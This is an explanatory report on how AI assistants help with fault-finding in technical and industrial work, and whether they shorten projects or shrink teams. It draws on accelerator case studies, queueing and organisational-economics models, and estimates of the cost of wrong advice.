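# AI-assisted troubleshooting in technical and industrial work: project time, team size and dangerous programmes

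## What troubleshooting involves and how an AI assistant takes part

Troubleshooting is the work of finding the cause of a fault or a failed result and fixing it. Mechanics do it on engines, operators do it in power stations, and laboratory staff do it on experiments that gave a wrong result or none. In the past few years, many of them have begun to ask large language models for help. A technician can describe a faulty machine to a model in ordinary words and get back likely causes and things to check.

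If finding faults takes up much of a technical project, help from AI models might shorten the project or let fewer people carry it out. The same could be true of dangerous programmes, meaning organised efforts to make weapons of mass destruction or mount serious cyberattacks, because the people in them also run into faults and can put questions to the same models. How much difference the help makes is disputed in both cases, and the answer depends partly on what the help consists of.

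### The diagnostic loop

A person troubleshooting a problem starts from a symptom, lists its possible causes, and runs a test to distinguish between them. She then repairs the fault she finds and checks whether the symptom has gone. If it has not, she repeats the process with a shorter list of causes.

*The role of modeling in troubleshooting* (2015), which takes its example from electronics, divides troubleshooting into four tasks: constructing the problem space, identifying the faulty subsystem, diagnosing the fault, and generating and verifying a solution. In much of this work, the troubleshooter compares readings from the broken apparatus with those she would expect from a working one. Someone who does not know how much current a working pump draws therefore cannot tell when a reading is abnormal.

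*Training of systematic diagnosis*, which grew out of training naval maintenance technicians, reports that novices struggled to recall what they knew when they had to think of causes or test them, and that they lost track of where they were in the process and what to do next. Instructors can teach some of this. *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* describes a course that combines a general strategy for any equipment with a breakdown of the particular system by function. According to *Structured Troubleshooting*, technicians who learned the method solved twice as many malfunctions as those with the traditional training, and in less time.

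Choosing which test to run takes a good deal of time. For example, an engineer may be troubleshooting a cooling-water pump that keeps tripping, meaning that a protective device keeps cutting its power. She has four possible causes in mind and can roughly estimate the probability of each from experience.

| Suspected cause | Probability | Hours to test | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: worn bearing | 40% | 4 | 10% |
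| B: debris in the impeller | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| C: overload relay out of adjustment | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| D: loose control wiring | 10% | 2 | 5% |

Suppose she begins with the most likely cause and works down. She always tests A, which takes 4 hours. She tests B only if the bearing is sound, which is 60% of the time, so B adds 0.6 hours on average. C adds 0.3 and D adds 0.2, for an average of 5.1 hours. If she goes by probability per hour instead, the order is B, C, A, D. B takes 1 hour, C adds 0.7, A adds 2 (she needs that test only half the time) and D adds 0.2. Changing the order alone reduces the average to 3.9 hours.

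*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), a paper that goes back to 1996, justifies this order as the best one by swapping neighbouring tests. Doing A before B saves the hour for B whenever A reveals the fault, an expected saving of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 hours. Doing B before A saves the four hours for A whenever B reveals the fault, an expected saving of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours. So B should go first. In general, the test with the higher ratio of probability to time should go first, and swapping every pair that is out of order sorts the whole sequence by that ratio. A better search order doesn't shorten the repair, because she will mend the same part whatever order she picks.

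The rule assumes that there is exactly one fault, that each test gives a clear answer, and that the effort a test takes does not depend on what she has already done. Each of these assumptions sometimes fails with real pumps. For example, a worn bearing and a loose wire can turn up together, and taking the pump apart for one test may leave little extra work for another.

Breese and Heckerman also allow for checking something that is not itself a suspected cause, as when a driver whose car will not start tries the headlights. For each possible result, the engineer works out the best order of tests to follow and how long it would take on average. If the time for the check plus the average of those times is less than the average for going straight to the tests, she should check first. Suppose the record of the motor's current takes a quarter of an hour to read, and a rise before the trip points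 to A or B while a normal current points to C or D. Checking the record first reduces the average from 3.9 hours to 3.05.

### Expert systems, repair stories and shared tips

In the 1980s, developers built expert systems for troubleshooting from if-then rules, which they drew from long interviews with specialists. Campbell Soup had one based on the knowledge of Aldo Cimino, an engineer close to retirement who knew how to keep the company's sterilising cookers running. Developers had to write every rule by hand, and the systems had no rules for faults that nobody had foreseen. In *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty*, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) used probabilities instead of fixed rules and applied them to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines, but someone still had to build a model for each kind of machine.

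*Training of systematic diagnosis* includes a trial of a knowledge-based guidance system. Its advice on strategy did not help the trainees, possibly because they lacked the basic skills to use it.

Around the same time, Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, followed the company's photocopier technicians on their calls. Xerox had given them manuals that laid out diagnosis step by step. Orr later wrote in his book *Talking about Machines* (1996) that the manuals often did not cover the hard faults, and that the technicians solved these by telling each other stories about earlier machines until an explanation fitted. They did this over lunch as well as at the customer's site.

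Some of their knowledge was tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing or watching and find it hard to put into words. A technician may recognise a failing bearing by its sound but be unable to describe that sound to someone who has never heard it. People pass on some of this knowledge through stories, but learning the rest seems to require time at the machine with someone who already has the skill. Tacit knowledge also matters in arguments about how hard weapons are to make.

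Xerox then tried to collect the part that people could write down. In the 1990s it first tried out Eureka, a shared database of tips, with technicians in France. A technician who found a fix wrote it up, colleagues checked it, and it went out to the others under the author's name. Readers still had to find the right tip and recognise that it applied.

### What a language model adds

In this report, an assistant is a language model that a person questions while doing the work, then acts on its answers. It can work from manuals and logbooks largely as they were written, whereas the older systems needed someone to write rules or build a model of the machine.

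Particle accelerators provide some of the best-described cases, including two tools in daily use near Chicago. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, where staff asked it about eight questions a day over two months. *eLog Analysis for Accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, Smart Search in Fermilab's control room, which finds past logbook entries by meaning and leaves the operator to read them.

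Other designs are still plans. *Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access* (Mirian, 2026) proposes an assistant for ELBE, an electron accelerator in Dresden. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for a detector at CERN that the ALICE experiment needs to record collisions. Fermilab's wider plans for AI are also at this stage. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) lists what the laboratory would need before its staff could routinely use AI to run the machines.

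All of the assistants rely on retrieval, which means fetching passages from manuals, logs or records for the model to answer from, because a general model has not been trained on a plant's private files. Software cuts the files into short passages and turns each into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question, picks the closest passages and gives them to the model with the question. Many systems also run a keyword search, because comparing these numbers is a poor way to find exact labels such as sensor names.

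Fetching the right passage is hard. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on the manuals of the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. There are over a hundred manuals, each with hundreds of procedures, and many procedures share their symptoms. If a pump's vibration readings are missing from the console, for instance, the cause may be a bad cable or a dead sensor, and the manual has a separate entry for each.

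When the question used the manual's own terms, the right passage was among the first four retrieved in 41% of attempts, compared with 19% when it used everyday synonyms. Rossi and colleagues judged 8% of their best model's answers wrong when the question was precise and named the right manual, 36% when it lacked one of these, and more than half when it lacked both. Beginners tend to ask imprecise questions and not know which manual to name. The models tested were small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and larger models may well handle imprecise questions better.

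Sainju and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, and got better results, though still with errors. On 50 test questions, the full system's answers contained 70% of the essential facts, compared with 64% for plain keyword search, but this difference could be due to chance. About 9% of the claims in the system's answers had no support in the records, and troubleshooting was one of its weaker areas. At the four American laboratories that Sulc and colleagues surveyed, jargon and acronyms often led to invented content.

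Sainju and colleagues call much of their facility's knowledge tacit, by which they mean that it sits in the records of specialist groups, where outsiders do not know to look. This is different from the tacit knowledge that Orr's technicians had. Retrieval is well suited to finding knowledge in records, but it cannot find what no one wrote down.

An assistant can also examine the state of the machine. ELBE's would take the time of a fault, pull the stored readings from just before and after it, and give the model their extremes, averages and trends, along with any logbook entries on the event. This would do the same job as the quarter-hour check of the pump's motor current, in much less time. But the software first has to find the right reading. The control system of the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in Berkeley, has more than 230,000 channels, and knowledge of what each one does is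 spread across many specialists. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (2025) argues that a language model cannot safely inspect a machine until it can reliably match a plain-language request to the right channel. Current models also accept pictures, so a technician can send a photo of a gauge or a burnt terminal if she can't describe it.

The next step is to propose causes. Mirian's design would return suspected causes and suggested checks, each with a reference to the record behind it. The Advanced Photon Source already has a similar troubleshooting mode, which looks for past chains of symptom, cause and repair. When asked why the stored beam had been lost, the system gave the immediate cause, the time and the recovery steps. It also found a related maintenance record but offered it only as background, because nothing in the files linked it to the loss.

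When Rossi and colleagues asked questions whose answers were not in the manuals, between 52 and 68% of the replies were wrong, even when the question was precise or named the right manual. An engineer facing a fault outside the records might still find the correct replies useful if she had no other lead, but she would have to work out for herself which ones were correct.

A model can also help choose the next test by ranking the options by their probability of finding the fault per hour of work, if it has both figures. The hours often depend on things that only the person on site knows, such as whether the plant can spare the pump until evening. Poor advice can also waste time. If an assistant working from the wrong manual sends the engineer to the loose wiring first, and she then checks B, C and A, her average time rises from 3.9 hours to 5.1. For such reasons, Miceli and colleagues want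 staff to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion that a person has to check. They write that higher-level decisions at Fermilab still depend heavily on what its operators and machine experts know.

### Assistants and agents

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps itself. The Advanced Light Source has used one on the real machine. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) asked it in a few sentences to move certain magnets through their range and measure how the beam size changed. The agent drew up a plan, found the channels, fetched three days of stored data, wrote and ran the scripts, and plotted the result. An operator had to approve any command that would change the machine. Preparation took minutes instead of the usual hours, though the measurement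 still took about an hour. This was a planned experiment, not a response to a fault, but operators do much of the same work (finding channels, pulling data, writing a quick analysis) under pressure when the beam goes down.

Writers use these terms differently. Sainju and colleagues call their system agentic because it can search again when its first draft looks weak. This report calls it an assistant because it only answers questions and reads instruments, and a person does any work needed on the accelerator.

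In the ALICE-FIT proposal, Mermer and colleagues would build the software as an agent that decides which data to query, but in the pilot it could only read data and give advice. Later it might offer a few buttons for procedures that experts have approved in advance, such as resetting a group of circuit boards. The operator would have to confirm each procedure, and the control system would block it if conditions were unsafe. The assistant would also recommend escalation, which means passing a problem to someone more expert when the person who met it cannot solve it. If good advice made escalation rarer, a facility might keep fewer experts on call.

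### Measuring the help

Researchers call the benefit of such a system uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than comparable people who have ordinary resources such as the internet. Uplift depends as much on the user as on the software. An assistant that only put the four pump tests in the best order would save 1.2 hours on average for someone who would have started with the most likely cause, but no time for an engineer who would have opened the impeller first anyway. A novice, someone with little or no training in the task, may have more to gain than either, or may be unable to carry out the tests.

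Mermer and colleagues plan to compare how long diagnosis takes with and without the assistant. This comparison can mislead, because the assistant will look slow if shift workers use it mainly for stubborn faults, and better than it is if the most skilled workers are the ones who like using it. A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning people or tasks by chance to work with or without the assistant. For the pump, a coin toss at each trip could decide whether the engineer may consult it. Over enough trips, the stubborn faults would be split about equally between the two groups, so a difference in average hours would be due to the assistant.

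## The case that assistants shorten projects and let smaller teams carry them out

Assistants could shorten projects and let smaller teams complete them by making teams less dependent on scarce experts, though saving an hour on each fault does not necessarily do either. When a technician cannot find a fault, she asks someone who knows more, then waits because experts are busy. Small teams also include specialists whom they need only now and then. Even an assistant that knows less than the experts could answer the more ordinary questions immediately. This would reduce the waiting, let each expert support more technicians, and let one engineer cover fields that used to require several people.

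Engineers and economists hold versions of this view, though they mostly write about AI in general rather than fault-finding. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, have "no doubt" that the development of machines and devices is moving towards more automation. They expect this to lower the demand for human expertise, and they list faster innovation and smaller development teams among its possible effects. They are describing systems that do most of the design work themselves, which they call science fiction for now. The economists Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that AI could ease the bottleneck caused by experts' limited time. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts smaller firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly.

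The time an assistant could save depends on how much of a project is spent on faults, which in software is a lot. Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, advised managers to set aside half the schedule for testing and debugging. Few of the projects he examined had planned for that much, but most ended up spending it. He also thought that extra staff could do little to speed up debugging, because so much of it has to be done in sequence. If he was right, a tool that shortens each step could speed up debugging more than hiring would.

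### Less waiting for experts

Suppose a project runs into 60 faults and the technicians escalate 24 of them, or 40%. If they wait two days for the expert each time, the waits total 48 days. If an assistant lets the technicians settle 12 of those faults themselves, the waits fall to 24 days. As long as the faults come one after another and work stops for each, the project finishes 24 days sooner, even though nobody diagnoses or repairs anything faster.

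The saving could be larger, because the expert's queue gets shorter too. Suppose she serves a whole plant, questions reach her at random, and each takes her half a day on average. If she is busy for a share *u* of her time, the average wait is the time per question multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), by the standard formula for a queue with one server. At 80% busy, that is 0.5 × 0.8/0.2, or two days. If the whole plant then sends her half as many questions, she is busy 40% of the time and the average wait drops to a third of a day. With 12 escalations remaining, the project's total wait would fall from 48 days to 4.

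That is too generous, since an assistant will mostly settle the easier questions and leave her the hard ones. If those take three quarters of a day each, she is busy 60% of the time, the wait is about 1.1 days, and the 12 waits come to 13.5 days. This is still a large improvement on 48 days, but it lasts only while she keeps her spare time. A manager who notices that an expert is free for two days a week may give her other work, or decide not to replace a colleague who leaves, and the queue will grow again. The plant can use her spare hours to shorten projects or to employ fewer experts, but it can't use the same hours for both.

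Asking the assistant also takes time. If the technician spends a quarter of a day with it on each of the 24 faults that she would otherwise have escalated straight away, she uses 6 days, which reduces the simple saving from 24 days to 18. Wrong answers waste even more time. In the shipyard tests, vague questions produced the most wrong answers, and the faults that technicians escalate are often the ones they can't describe well.

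The weakest part of the example is the assumption that work stops during each wait, since technicians usually have other work to do. If the 24 escalations fall evenly on three parts of the project that run in parallel, each part waits 16 days, and halving the escalations ends the project only 8 days sooner. How much a wait delays the project depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the project time.

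### More workers per expert

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explained why so many organisations arrange help in tiers. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems, and specialists take the rarer and harder ones. This makes sense when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. A technician looking at a tripped pump may not know whether she needs an electrician or a bearing specialist. She tries to solve the problem herself and passes it up if she fails, so the specialists never see the routine cases.

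In the model, each worker meets one problem per period, and the expert takes a fraction *h* of that period to answer a question. Each worker uses *h* × (share escalated) of the expert's time, so one expert can serve 1/(*h* × share escalated) workers. With *h* = 0.1 and 40% escalated, that is 1/0.04, or 25 workers. The table shows what happens when an assistant changes *h* or the share escalated.

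| Expert's time per question (*h*) | Share escalated | Workers per expert | Experts for 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 25 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 50 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 33 | 3 |

Halving the share escalated doubles the expert's reach, from 25 workers to 50. An assistant might also reduce the time she spends on each question, for example by writing up the symptoms and the tests already done. The third row shows the effect of doing both. In the last row, the assistant handles the easy questions, so the average question that reaches the expert takes her 50% longer, and much of the gain disappears.

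The effect on headcount is small. A team of 100 workers needs 2 experts instead of 4, so it shrinks from 104 people to 102, or by about 2%. Even if an expert costs three times as much as a worker, the wage bill falls by only about 5%. The gain is much more valuable to an organisation that can find workers but not experts. Its four experts could support 200 workers instead of 100, and it could take on projects it would otherwise turn down. On this argument, assistants help an organisation do more with the experts it has, rather than making any one team much smaller.

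AI could reduce staff numbers more in organisations with several layers of management. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives conditions under which AI never increases the best number of layers and sometimes reduces it. With fewer layers and the same number of front-line workers, each manager has to supervise more people on average. For example, 125 workers in groups of five need 25 supervisors, 5 managers and 1 director, a total of 31 supervisory staff. With one layer fewer, the average group has to grow to about 11, and about 12 supervisory staff are enough. Total staff falls from 156 to about 137, or by 12%. This would require AI to take over most of the coordination that the missing layer did, which is far more than answering technicians' questions.

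The number of workers one person can supervise is also limited. In the model of *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI takes over the routine part of supervision, but some decisions still need a person. If these decisions take a share *f* of a manager's time for each worker, she can supervise at most 1/*f* workers. An expert who spends 2% of her time per worker signing off risky repairs can therefore support at most 50 workers, however good their assistant is.

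The supply of experts may also become a problem over time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) extended the theory to people of differing skill in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*. They found that low-skilled workers in such hierarchies learn and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone. Something similar could happen to technicians who get their answers from an assistant. If few of them become experts, the plant will struggle to replace the two it kept.

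### Which workers gain

Ide and Talamàs put AI into a hierarchy of this kind. In their model, a person's knowledge is a number *z* between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve alone. Workers take on problems and pass those they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". Each solver serves *n* workers, where *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1. This is Garicano's calculation, with 1 − *z* as the share of problems escalated. The AI has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run as many copies of it as their computing power allows.

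The results depend on whether the AI only advises workers, as an assistant does, or can also do their job itself, as an agent would. Advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most. If the AI can solve 85% of problems, a worker who could solve 20% alone can solve 85% with its advice. In the model, computing power is so plentiful that the advice is free, and the worker receives the gain as higher wages because employers compete for workers.

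Someone who can already solve 80% of her problems gets much less from the AI, because she needs help with only a fifth of them and it can solve a quarter of those. She would rather ask a human expert who knows more, because in this model she can pass a problem on only once. The most knowledgeable people may gain or lose from advice-only AI, since it can compete with them as an adviser. If firms use it at all, at least some people's wages fall.

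Agents, which can do routine work themselves, shift the gains towards the most knowledgeable people. These people always gain, because they can leave routine work to many copies of the AI and deal with the exceptions. When the AI is weak, the least knowledgeable people lose, because it competes with them for routine work and the best experts switch from helping people to helping the AI. When it is strong enough, the least knowledgeable gain too. People whose knowledge just matches the AI's always lose. Total output is higher than with AI that only gives advice. In an earlier abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), the two economists concluded that agents with a worker's level of knowledge lead to smaller firms. The evidence from economic theory for smaller organisations therefore concerns agents more than the assistants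 that most technicians have.

Whether an AI counts as weak or strong depends on how skilled the people around it are. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same system could do the work of an ordinary worker in a rich country and of an expert in a poor one. By the same reasoning, an assistant might make little difference at a large laboratory with its own specialists but a big difference at a remote plant with none.

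Several of the model's assumptions favour the case for assistants. It covers only thinking work, but a technician also needs access to the machine and some manual skill. It assumes AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples, which requires that the examples exist. It also assumes there is more work than people and AI can do together, so anyone a firm no longer needs finds another job. In a version of the model without this assumption, where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

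### Specialists whom a project needs part of the time

On the figures above, a team of 10 workers needs 0.4 of an expert without an assistant and 0.2 with one. It can't easily employ a fraction of an expert, so it has to take on a whole one, borrow one or go without. In small teams this constraint matters more than the number of questions each expert can answer, and the argument that assistants allow smaller teams is strongest on this point.

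Suppose a project needs eight specialties, such as vacuum systems, power electronics and control software, each for a quarter of the time. The work adds up to two full-time jobs, but the project needs eight people if each knows only one field. If an assistant lets each engineer cover four fields, two people are enough. The team shrinks by 75%, compared with 2% in the example of the 100 workers.

Smaller teams also spend less time coordinating. Brooks pointed out that if each part of a job has to be coordinated separately with every other part, the number of links among *n* people is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so eight people have 28 links and two people have one. If each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week, the team of eight spends 28 working hours a week on coordination, on top of the 80 hours that the project itself takes, while the team of two spends one hour. Each newcomer also has to learn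 the project's goals and plan, so the team of two has a quarter as much briefing to do.

Brooks reports figures that fit this from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, who studied nine large software systems, each with more than 25 programmers. Programmers who had very few interactions with each other produced about 10,000 instructions per person per year, compared with 1,500 for those who had many. But the systems with many interactions may have been harder to write. Brooks raised the same doubt about similar figures from Bell Laboratories, where he could not tell whether complicated programs had needed more people or larger groups had got less done per person.

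One engineer with an assistant might also solve problems that neither could solve alone. *The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the single scale of knowledge with two fields, and a problem may need enough knowledge of both. Suppose an engineer knows enough mechanics for 90% of problems but enough electronics for only 30%, while her assistant knows enough for 50% and 80%. If difficulty in one field is unrelated to difficulty in the other, she can solve 27% of problems alone (0.9 × 0.3) and the assistant can solve 40%. If they pass problems back and forth but each works alone, they can solve 52% between them, because 15% are problems that both can solve. If they combine her mechanics with its electronics on the same problem, they can solve 72%.

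This calculation assumes that she can use the assistant's knowledge of electronics as effectively as her own, which is doubtful. She has to recognise that a problem is partly electronic, describe it properly and notice when the answer is wrong, and all three are hard in a field she barely knows. She also has to do the tests herself. An assistant can tell her which terminals to measure, but it can't give her practice at working safely in a high-voltage cabinet, or the licence she may need to open it.

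The example also holds only if the project would otherwise have employed eight specialists of its own. A large laboratory would more likely share them among projects. If four projects each use a quarter of every specialist's time, replacing the eight specialists with two generalists per project would still take eight people. The laboratory would not need fewer staff, though its projects may spend less time waiting for specialists who are busy elsewhere. The saving in staff is greatest for start-ups, isolated sites and other small groups that have no one to share with.

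Brooks's count similarly assumes that everyone on the team must talk to everyone else. In many projects the vacuum specialist never needs to talk to the programmer, so the eight have far fewer than 28 links to eliminate. One person who covers four fields also still has some coordination to do, because she has to keep the parts consistent. Brooks cites data on single programmers suggesting that effort grows faster than program size even when the only communication is "that of a man with his memories".

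Two people also can't do eight jobs at once. Each specialty is needed a quarter of the time on average, but some weeks are busier, and if five are needed at once while the machine starts up, the smaller team will take longer. Brooks thought managers could usually plan a project with fewer people if they allowed more months. The two-person team avoids this trade-off only because the eight specialists were idle or doing other work most of the time. It is also more fragile, since one resignation removes half the team and four specialties.

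### Smaller teams or more projects

An organisation that needs fewer people for each project can cut staff or start more projects. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect firms to grow. Economists have long held that the difficulty of coordinating people limits the size of firms. If AI agents greatly reduce that difficulty, a firm can hold a wider range of skills and compete in more markets.

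*The Headless Firm* argues that cheaper internal coordination favours larger firms only where the knowledge built into their processes stays valid for a long time. In medicine, law or software, that knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the cost of rewriting internal systems to keep up grows faster than the firm does. AI also makes it cheaper to buy services from outside. The paper therefore predicts that firms will become smaller in fast-changing fields, while those in stable fields may grow. By that reasoning, a power station operator, whose equipment changes little over decades, would have less reason to shrink than a software company.

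These predictions concern whole firms, and a firm can grow while its teams get smaller. If the laboratory with eight specialists used assistants to run eight projects with one engineer each, its headcount would stay the same. Researchers who measured only headcount in a field study would miss the change, so testing this position requires counting the people on each project.

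## The case that most of the saving is lost at the level of the whole project

Sceptics can accept that assistants help people find faults faster and still expect little change in how long projects take or how many people they need, mainly because finding faults is only one part of a project. If the other parts take as long as before, even a large cut in the time spent finding faults shortens the project only slightly, and waiting and wrong answers can use up some of that saving. Most writers who make these arguments are discussing chip design, AI agents or whole economies, but the reasoning also applies to technicians with an assistant.

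### How much of the project gets faster

The basic calculation comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer little when much of its program has to run in sequence. For a project, it is:

new time = old time × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the old time that the assistant speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose engineers spend 15 weeks of a 100-week project on diagnostic reasoning, which means deciding what might be wrong and what to check. An assistant that doubles their speed at this reduces the project to 100 × (0.85 + 0.075), or 92.5 weeks. One that makes them ten times faster reduces it to 86.5 weeks. Speeding up diagnostic reasoning alone cannot bring the project below 85 weeks, because the other work still takes that long.

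Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, makes the same calculation for chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing the design and an AI tool makes that part 20 times faster, the whole job gets only 1.235 times faster, which saves 19% of the time. The one-fifth figure is only an illustration. Chip-design software companies advertise much larger gains, such as Synopsys's figure of up to 50 times for one workflow, but Wang notes that none of these figures measures the time to deliver a whole chip.

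The saving depends heavily on *p*, which is easy to overestimate. If *p* were 0.5, the share that Brooks set aside for testing and debugging, doubling the speed would save 25 weeks. But part of that half is spent running tests and making repairs, which advice alone does not speed up. In the pump example, the tests took hours, and deciding their order probably took minutes. The better order still shortened the search, although no single test got faster, so a fair estimate of the saving has to include the tests that good advice makes unnecessary.

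The same arithmetic applies to team size. If ten people spend 15% of their hours on diagnostic reasoning and an assistant halves that, there is still enough work for 9.25 people. The team could shrink by one person at most, and perhaps not at all if each person has a skill the others lack. This does not rebut the argument about part-time specialists, where the saving comes from having one engineer cover several fields and doesn't require anyone to work faster.

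### Time off the critical path

The saving of 7.5 weeks also assumes that all 15 weeks lie on the critical path. Suppose the engineers spend 6 of them debugging control software while they wait for a magnet that the supplier will deliver in week 40. With the assistant, the software is ready 3 weeks earlier, but the magnet still arrives in week 40, so the project finishes 4.5 weeks sooner instead of 7.5. Wang makes the same point about chips, where a faster tool saves no calendar time if its output would have been ready before the next scheduled review anyway.

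The critical path can also move. Suppose two parts of a project run in parallel, one taking 60 weeks and the other 57, and all the fault-finding is in the longer one. Saving 7.5 weeks of fault-finding shortens that part to 52.5 weeks, but the other still takes 57, so the project ends only 3 weeks sooner.

Faster reasoning can create new delays, because an assistant can suggest causes more quickly than a team can test them. If the engineers share one test rig, they wait longer for it as it gets busier, just as they do for a busy expert. If suggestions arrive faster than the rig can test them, the queue keeps growing. Wang proposes screening ideas with cheap checks and saving the expensive equipment for the most promising ones. In software firms, the queue may form at code review.

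### The cost of wrong advice

With an assistant, the average time to find a fault is:

expected time = time to ask and check + (chance of a wrong answer × cost of the false lead)

People who follow a false lead spend time acting on the wrong answer, noticing that it has not worked, and then finding the real cause without help.

Suppose an engineer would need 4 hours to find a fault on her own. Asking the assistant and checking its answer takes half an hour, and she still ends up with a wrong answer 20% of the time. If the suspect part is in a control cabinet, a false lead takes 5 hours, one to swap the part and see that nothing has changed and four to find the cause herself. Her expected time is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 hours, so the assistant saves her 2.5 hours. If the suspect part is inside a vacuum chamber, she has to open the chamber and then pump the air out again, and a false lead takes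 30 hours. Her expected time is 0.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.5 hours, so the assistant adds 2.5 hours. Using the assistant takes as long as working alone when a false lead takes 17.5 hours.

This comparison is biased against the assistant because it leaves out the false leads engineers follow on their own. If she is wrong 10% of the time without help, the vacuum fault takes her 4 + 0.1 × 30, or 7 hours on average, which is slightly longer than with the assistant. Only the additional errors she makes when using the assistant should count against it.

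*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates the break-even time for correcting a wrong answer, using an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so the AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5/0.245). GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a current model might do this task well, but a technician may not know beforehand which of her questions are beyond her assistant.

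Errors waste less time when they are caught early. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised an AI agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They finished 13.5% sooner when they checked its work along the way than when they checked only at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but when the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer. These tasks lasted a few minutes, and an early error in a long project could waste far more time.

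A false lead may also be useful, since an engineer who finds the pump's wiring sound has ruled out one possible fault. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows for this in a model where workers who detect an AI's error can reuse part of its output, but reducing the effort of redoing the work by a fifth hardly changed the results.

### What engineers stop looking for

Advice can do harm even when everything in it is correct, if people stop looking for what it leaves out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this happens when engineers begin a hazard analysis, a list of the ways a machine could hurt someone, by reviewing one that an AI has drafted. The paper gives four reasons:

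- The draft sets the categories, so hazards that do not fit them are harder to think of.
- Engineers spend most of their effort checking what the AI found and have little left to search for more.
- If they do find something it missed, they are more likely to doubt themselves and drop it.
- Managers who have seen the AI produce a draft in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis.

Siddique turns these into numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. For the hazards that the AI misses, the four effects multiply the engineer's ability by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which leaves about a tenth of it. She therefore finds only about 9% of them, and the combined result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68%. By the paper's formula, the AI would need to find about 84% on its own before the pair did as well as the engineer alone. (The paper gives this threshold as 74%,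 which does not follow from the formula.)

This is a theoretical model, and Siddique says that nobody has measured its four numbers in safety engineering. The second, the assumption that engineers keep only 30% of their effort for their own search, accounts for most of the loss. The loss also depends on the order of work. If the engineer completes her own analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps, the model gives 90%, which is better than her result alone.

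In troubleshooting, the effect is probably weaker. If a pump keeps tripping after an engineer has tested every cause on her AI assistant's list, she will usually realise that the list was incomplete, whereas a missed hazard can stay hidden until someone gets hurt. A narrow list can still prolong the search, and a design flaw that everyone overlooks early in a project can be expensive to correct later.

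### One improved step among many

Many projects fail if any one of their steps fails. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of such work, named after the component whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. In the model, each worker has a skill level *q*, the average share of the product's value that survives her part of the work. Output depends on all the workers' *q* values multiplied together. The model assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm cannot make up for one poor worker by adding a second.

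An assistant that is moderately useful at every step of a project helps more than one that is excellent at a single step. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed together 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). An assistant that raises one step to 99% increases this to 38%, while one that raises all ten steps to 95% instead increases it to 60%. If every failure means starting again from the beginning, the team needs 2.9 attempts on average without the assistant, 2.6 with one much better step, and 1.7 with ten slightly better ones.

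The assumption that a failed project must start again from the beginning is harsh. If engineers can identify the failed steps and repeat only those, a ten-step project takes about 11 steps of work on average, compared with 29 if they restart each time. Troubleshooting is meant to identify the failed step, so assistants could save a lot of work in projects where people now start over because they can't tell what went wrong. This works only if the failure doesn't ruin the other steps. A team can replace one bad part in a pump, but it may have to repeat a whole experiment if a late mistake ruins the only sample. Kremer also considers work in stages where people catch mistakes as they go, and finds that the most reliable workers belong at the later stages, because mistakes there destroy more work.

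*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides fixed hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better. A project team that used its saved hours this way might succeed more often without finishing any attempt sooner or reducing its staff.

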